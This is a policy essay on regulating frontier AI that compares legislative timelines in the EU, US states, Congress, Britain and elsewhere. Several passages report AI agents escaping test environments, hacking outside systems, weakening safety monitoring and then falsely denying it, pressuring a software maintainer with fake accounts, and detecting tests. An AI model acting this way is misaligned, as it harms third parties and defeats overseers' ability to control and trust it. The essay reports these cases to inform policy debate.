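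They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. For that evidence they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national bodies, and on journal articles where neither had reviewed the question.

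Of 88 alleged false alarms, only four were confirmed. In 28 the risk was real, and in 32 the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Governments had never regulated another 11. In seven, critics had looked at only part of the risk, and six involved trading one risk against another. The real risks included ozone depletion, which a 1994 book had called a false alarm seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

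The most harmful of the four false alarms followed an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base in January 1976, which infected twelve soldiers, one of whom died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". The epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths by mid-December. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, but the proposal would have kept the decision correctable, as Collingridge recommended. The other three false alarms, over a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation, did mainly economic harm.

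Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner do seem to have classified some risks as real too readily. They include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, for example, although the FDA regards it as generally safe. The 32 undecided cases matter even more, because if all of them proved groundless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent of the total.

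Another problem is that most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles, many by critics of precautionary regulation. This strengthens the finding in one respect, since critics had good reason to pick their best examples and most of those failed. But the sample cannot show how often regulation is unnecessary, because a pointless rule on an obscure chemical may never attract a critic. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues warned of this kind of bias in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), during a dispute over a different book. Their own comparison of American and European policy used a representative sample of 100 risks.

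The way the cases were chosen also weakens the claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The European Environment Agency's first volume covered only missed warnings, and its editors had asked industry for counter-examples but received no suitable ones. The agency says only five of the 34 case studies across the series describe precautionary action.

The study's main limitation for AI is its definition of a false alarm. The definition covers a rule only if the risk was absent, so it leaves out badly designed or excessive rules against real risks. British ministers who resist an early AI law mostly fear a rule of that kind, and the study contains almost no evidence on how common such rules are.

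### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI should be easier to regulate than cotton mills were, because only a handful of companies build the leading models and inspectors would not need to visit thousands of sites. CFC production was similarly concentrated, with a small number of chemical firms making most of the supply. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can modify and run. Governments also lack the influence they had over geneticists in 1976, because AI companies do not depend on public grants.

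Governments may be slow to act on AI because some of its harms could be hard to see in advance. Anyone could understand the photographs of thalidomide's victims, and scientists measured the ozone hole before it had caused many cancers. Some AI harms, such as cyberattacks, are visible already, but loss of control on a large scale might give no comparable warning. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that the best case for acting early on rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience of them. He also warns that poorly analysed precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

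Governments relied heavily on experience of weapons in use when they agreed treaties to control them. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but a comprehensive ban came only in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) conjectures that AI will allow less time, because rules would have to be in place before a dangerous capability came into use.

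Several of the earlier rules imposed little burden because substitutes existed. Doctors could prescribe other sedatives, and chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs. Hansen and Tickner found that substitutes also limit the harm from a mistaken restriction. Restrictions on food irradiation, for example, did little harm partly because better hygiene could achieve the same result. A country that lost access to a leading AI model would have to use a weaker one, which could matter a great deal in defending against attackers who had the stronger one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that restriction is also difficult because AI's military and economic uses overlap, so restricting the first would mean restricting the second. Requiring a test before release is less burdensome than a ban, though, because a model that passes is still available.

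The largest difference is how fast the technology changes while legislators work. The CFCs that governments restricted in 1987 were the same chemicals that Molina and Rowland had written about in 1974. Social media changed more while Parliament was considering the Online Safety Bill. ChatGPT appeared before the bill passed, and in 2024 Ofcom had to explain which chatbots the new law covered. With AI, even in the 11 months that Congress needed in 1962, METR's time horizon would grow about threefold at a doubling time of 7 months, or about eightfold at 3.6 months. The 1962 drug law has lasted because it requires companies to prove that every new drug works before they sell it, including kinds of medicine that did not exist when Congress voted.

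## Binding rules passed, postponed and dropped

In early December 2026, the EU, California and South Korea had binding rules in force for developers of the most capable models, and New York's were due to take effect four weeks later. China regulated AI services offered to its public, and Japan had an AI law without penalties. Britain, Canada, Australia and the US federal government had no statute aimed at frontier developers, although each had previously promised, drafted or imposed such rules.

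### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sifting job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can be put to many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for these models to its version. That November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, but in December negotiators settled on binding rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal.

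Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks" such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 calculations.

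A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. Euronews (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI said they would sign it and that Meta refused. Meta must still follow the law, and the Commission has said that companies that don't sign the code can expect closer scrutiny.

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU took 39, 51, 63 or 75 months, depending on which date is used as the endpoint.

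The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

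The Commission had reason to use these powers almost at once. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

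Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then be fined.

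In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, a doubt raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an agent that broke out of a closed test was still in testing. The Commission could answer that the agent entered real-world conditions when it attacked someone else's computers. If the developer's reading prevailed, the Act would not cover one of the situations that most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

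On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies should "get their house in order" and that the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, because the EU had just postponed the rules on high-risk systems and the known formal steps against frontier developers were requests for information. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers when talking is not enough.

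The AI Office may also lack people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Most governments have no comparable legal power, and so have no specialists enforcing one.

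### The rules the EU postponed

The duties on high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force on 27 July. It was part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Member states gave final approval on 29 June.

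High-risk systems sold on their own now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months, and those built into products such as lifts have until 2 August 2028, a delay of 24 months. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the member states' Council, also describes a new ban, starting in December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

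The Commission's main defence was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires a recruitment tool, for example, to be accurate and robust, but leaves European standards bodies to define what that means in practice and how to test it. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, and the bodies missed the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports the reasoning that companies should have standards, specifications and guidelines before the requirements start. Otherwise, a small firm would have to guess what compliance meant, and regulators in different countries might interpret the requirements differently.

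Many of those regulators were not ready either. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing for this figure.

Critics replied that companies did not need the standards to comply with the Act. Following one only lets a company presume that it complies. The Act also lets the Commission write substitutes, called common specifications, when the standards bodies fail to deliver. More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had attacked the wider omnibus package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. Critics could also point to the Commission changing its mind under pressure. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year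 pause, and Regnier told reporters there would be none. The Commission proposed the postponement four and a half months later.

The Commission was probably right that the high-risk rules would have worked badly in August 2026. Its defence of how this came about is weaker, because it had known for more than a year that the standards were late and could have started on substitutes. Legislators fixed one weakness in its proposal, which tied the new start date to the readiness of the standards, up to a final date. The adopted law sets fixed dates, so the standards bodies cannot change the timetable by finishing early or late, although legislators could still vote for another delay.

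The omnibus changed little for frontier developers. Lawfare points out that it left the powers over general-purpose models alone, so it is poor evidence that the EU has become more lenient on the gravest risks. It matters more to people affected by these systems, such as job applicants whom an employer rejects using a tool built on a frontier model. The omnibus also shows how fast the EU can legislate when a deadline is close. It entered into force eight months after it was proposed, in about a fifth of the time the Act took, though moving dates is far easier than writing rules.

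### American states

The first binding American rule for frontier developers was an executive order, which a president can issue or revoke without Congress. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report to the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule for regular reporting.

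California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and the model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic, after securing amendments, said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

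California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. His objection to the thresholds was reasonable, but it supported covering more models, whereas the veto left them all uncovered.

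Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener tried again with SB 53, which he introduced on 7 January 2025, and added its main duties in July, after the academics had reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and special liability.

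SB 53 therefore requires a company to keep promises that it wrote itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards in its own framework, which OpenAI denied. Before SB 53, such a complaint would have concerned only broken promises, not a possible breach of the law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its sponsors introduced it. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed that ban and cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the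 state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Congress and preemption

American companies have mostly focused their political effort on preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws. They argue that fifty sets of rules would be costly and contradictory. Opponents answer that Congress has proposed removing the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones.

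In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill but gave up in December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's legislation remained law.

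On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made a more serious offer, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like SB 53, it applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and required them to publish safety frameworks. These had to cover risks from a company's internal use of a model, including the risk of the model getting around human oversight. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

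In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could still have regulated how the models were used. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call notes that the bill's text contained no distinction between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

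Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He thought it would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which still called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Carson's objection had force, because the draft would have frozen state law for three years when the systems change every few months. Yet it would also have given the other 47 states frontier rules they lacked. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House.

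In September senators were working on a tougher bill. It would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could appeal to a federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributes these terms to a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would also override state laws, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have.

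John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Nobody had published a text by mid-September. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trahan will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying when companies are liable for harm their AI systems cause. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency. In October, senior House Democrats had asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways the designers did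 not intend. From January, they will be able to compel executives to testify.

None of the 2026 proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The Senate draft is in a worse position because Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them control its progress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, still expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

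Hashim is optimistic because of the size of the Democratic victory, which on the morning after the vote looked like as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump is the larger obstacle, because he has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would have to win over 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a defeat. Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass each year to keep the government running, which Trump would find harder to veto.

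### Britain's promise

The Labour Party's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the government's programme for the parliamentary session, said that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation to place requirements on those companies. That wording was softer than the manifesto's, and the list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI.

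In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Officials had hoped to publish a bill before Christmas, but in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it until at least the summer, partly to align with the new Trump administration.

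In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government had just had a long dispute with the House of Lords. This made a narrow bill on a handful of companies depend on a dispute involving publishers, musicians and film studios across the country. He left the job that September without introducing the bill.

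Labour has since changed its leader and its technology ministers. Andy Burnham did not make the 2024 promise, but he leads a government elected on it. In September 2026, at his first party conference as leader, he spoke of a "new global code" for AI, Breese reports. In December Reynolds rejected a legal duty to submit models for testing. Nearly 29 months after the King's Speech, ministers have not introduced a bill on frontier developers, though a cyber security bill contains a clause on AI.

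The government is late by its own standard, since Kyle's deadline passed in November 2025. Ministers also changed their position during the delay, which makes it hard to describe as one long deliberation. They first described the bill as a modest step that would put existing agreements into law, then as a large one that needed more time, and they now doubt that a legal duty to test is wise at all. Each position may have been reasonable when ministers took it, but for most of the period they were saying that a law was coming rather than arguing against one.

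### Other countries

China moved fastest. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Companies must assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register them with the authorities. The rules are strict, but much of what they regulate is political content, and they exempt models not offered to the Chinese public. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a broader AI law, but the 2025 plan did not.

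South Korea's parliament merged 19 bills, the earliest from May 2024, into an AI Basic Act, which it passed on 26 December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which might embarrass a company that spends billions on computing but would barely affect its finances. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

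Japan's cabinet approved an AI bill on 28 February 2025, parliament passed it on 28 May, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The law mainly promotes AI. Officials can investigate misuse and give guidance, and companies have a duty to cooperate but face no penalty for refusing.

Canada tried to pass binding rules earlier than most countries, introducing an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Critics complained that the act left nearly everything important to later regulations, and ministers rewrote much of it during committee study. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and the parliamentary session ended. His successor's government has not revived it.

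In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In December 2025 ministers dropped the idea and said they would rely on existing laws and a new safety institute. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government did not hear of it until September. James Arnott, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Breese that under Australian or British law an AI agent apparently cannot be liable for fraud, which makes it harder to apply existing law to an act that no person intended. By November, less than a year after dropping the guardrails, ministers were planning a crackdown, the Australian magazine Information Age reported.

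### Months from proposal to force

The table counts whole months, rounded to the nearest one. For unfinished measures it counts to early December 2026.

| Measure | Start | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI rules | April 2023 | In force August 2023 | 4 |
| Japan, AI law | February 2025 | Fully in force September 2025 | 6 |
| EU, digital omnibus on AI | November 2025 | In force July 2026 | 8 |
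| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | In force January 2026 | 12 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | May 2024 | In force January 2026 | 20 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 | 22 |
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 39 |
| EU, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | Applied from August 2025 | 51 |
| EU, power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | Began August 2026 | 63 |
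| US, Obernolte-Trahan draft | June 2026 | Pending, as the FRONTIER Act | 6 so far |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails | September 2024 | Dropped December 2025 | 15 |
| Britain, promised frontier law | July 2024 | No bill | 29 so far |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | June 2022 | Lapsed January 2025 | 31 |

Some of these figures make the legislature look faster than it was. California's 12 months become 23 if the count starts with SB 1047, and SB 53 would hardly have passed so easily without that earlier bill. The EU's figures make it look slower than it was, because they count from April 2021, when nobody had yet proposed duties for general-purpose models.

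The table also does not show what each law can make a developer do. Japan's took six months and carries no penalty. California's took a year, and a company can comply by publishing a plan and keeping to it. The EU's took more than five years and gives the EU the power to inspect a model, order changes and remove it from a market of 450 million people. Legislators in California and New York moved faster and got their bills signed by dropping the provisions that companies disliked most. Part of the EU's extra time went on negotiating stronger duties, but part went on a waiting period that gave developers a year in which they could break the rules without penalty.

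China is an exception to this pattern. Officials there issued strict rules in four months, without having to win a legislative vote or negotiate with an opposition. The rules are also the only measure in force that comes close to requiring approval before release, since a company must register a public service of this kind before launching it. However, officials mostly check the service's political content, and a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download may not count as offering a service.

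## The argument that governments are moving too slowly

Knowing how many months a law took does not settle whether it came too late. Critics who say that governments are too slow on frontier AI rely on five premises, although few critics state all of them:

1. AI capability is growing faster than the means of managing it.
2. Some of the possible harms are severe and irreversible.
3. Developers will not restrain themselves enough without legal duties.
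4. Safeguards take so long to build that work must start before the danger is plain.
5. The public wants governments to act faster.

The fullest British version of the argument is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats on Liam Byrne's committee, so the criticism comes largely from the government's own side.

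### Capability and the means of managing it

Measures of AI capability have been doubling within months, while the methods for controlling AI systems have no comparable record of improvement. AISI thinks current methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). For example, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use other software to monitor its agents. Either method might fail with a stronger model that can detect testing or monitoring.

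AISI ran into this problem in its own work. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test, so they may have become better behaved or merely better at spotting tests.

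Signs of trouble have also appeared outside the laboratory. In the transcript Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister says the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise.

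The centre's own account of the attacks is the best objection to the premise. CyberScoop reported in November that the centre considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. If so, the means of managing the attacks already existed and organisations had not used them. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. *Guardrails for growth* points out that this protects a service only if somebody can identify the affected systems and install the fix, which is often slow work for people.

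"The means of managing it" therefore covers things improving at very different rates, and nobody has a single measure for them. The premise is weakest for everyday cyberattacks. It is much stronger for the control of highly capable agents, where the government's own testers know of no reliable method. In the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to Burnham, even those testers were unsure how fast the gap might widen.

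### Severe and irreversible harm

Associated Press reports that MI6 is tracking how rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, attack critical infrastructure and undermine the cryptography on which the world economy depends. Some of these harms, such as a pandemic, would be irreversible. Others would be hard to stop because "released models cannot be recalled," as Metreweli said, according to Constantin. That is a strong reason to test models before release, as she has asked developers to do. In her speech Metreweli also described a world of constant hostile acts short of war, with no settled rules on how to respond. Autonomous tools would make a misjudgement more likely in those conditions.

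The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, was calmer. Asked about the speech the same day, he said that AI was "like any technology" and that people needed to make sure it was "properly directed". Metreweli said that MI6 had a privileged view of the danger, but the service does not publish the evidence behind its assessments. Outsiders have to judge largely from incidents, and the known incidents of 2026 did limited damage. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

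Experts, too, continue to disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

### The case against severe risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the most developed sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean they think AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to rely on those products. They argue that the last step depends on how quickly organisations change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and power stations. They conclude that society has longer to adapt than the pace of new models suggests.

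Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, which depends on the access people give it. Engineers already know how to limit that access, monitor machines and build in ways to shut them down. A model cannot always detect malicious requests, because an email asking someone to open an attachment may be ordinary business or the start of a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defences against misuse are outside the model, in email filters and well-protected networks. They want governments to make society more resilient, and fear that restricting who can build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

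Ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, which is consistent with this account. The companies' own incidents fit it poorly, because the account assumes that people decide how much access a system has, and several of the agents in those incidents obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these were familiar security failures, which the companies contained and can fix. That is a fair answer for today's agents, but it depends on containment improving at least as fast as the agents do.

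A second group of sceptics doubts the experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with studies in the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes human language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into what the animals did. Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the AI work, including a lack of control conditions and a readiness to describe models as if they had human motives. Their criticism applies to demonstrations like the blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4. They asked for better science and did not claim that the risk was absent. AISI's replay of the July incident is closer to what they wanted because it compared the model's behaviour under different instructions, and its results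 were not reassuring.

There is also experimental evidence against the fear that AI will help amateurs make weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, so written instructions may be a small part of what a novice lacks. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and did not measure AI's effect on people with training.

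Others question the motives behind the warnings. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that rivalry within the American industry explains the alarm about open-weight models at least as well as safety concerns do. A company that sells access to its models does gain if governments restrict free alternatives, so what companies say about their competitors should be checked. But commercial rivalry is a weaker explanation for the warnings from AISI and MI6, which don't sell models, or from employees who have resigned.

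Taken together, the sceptics' arguments make a catastrophe look less likely and less imminent, but not impossible. Critics of government need only show a risk large enough to justify the measure they want, and a more burdensome measure requires a larger risk. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government said this was not the right approach. A ban could mean giving up enormous benefits, so it needs strong evidence of danger. A duty to report incidents would impose little burden, and would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about nearly everything.

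### Whether companies will restrain themselves

News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the Australian government, and in the meantime OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

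OpenAI has also held itself back. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. No law required these steps, and they are the best evidence against the premise, since a company that cared only about speed would have released the model and said nothing about most of the incidents.

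On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

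Former OpenAI employees have taken their concerns to Parliament. The witness list for 13 October in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) begins with four researchers, including former employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, followed by AISI's director and two senior civil servants. Describing the day in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said there was "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

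The companies' promises vary considerably in substance. At a White House summit on 29 September, technology executives and President Trump signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". A week before the summit, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

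Some companies say that promises are not enough. Anthropic told Governor Newsom in October that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A court could use that power against Anthropic's own products, although a large company may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. Burnham told MPs that he had heard from some in the leading laboratories that "intervention is needed".

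Companies' incentives give critics another reason to doubt self-restraint. A company that pauses bears all the losses from the pause and may fall behind its competitors. If it does not pause and an accident follows, much of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. A conscientious company may still pause, but the public's safety also depends on the least careful developer of a dangerous model, and OpenAI's decision to stop for eleven days did not bind other developers.

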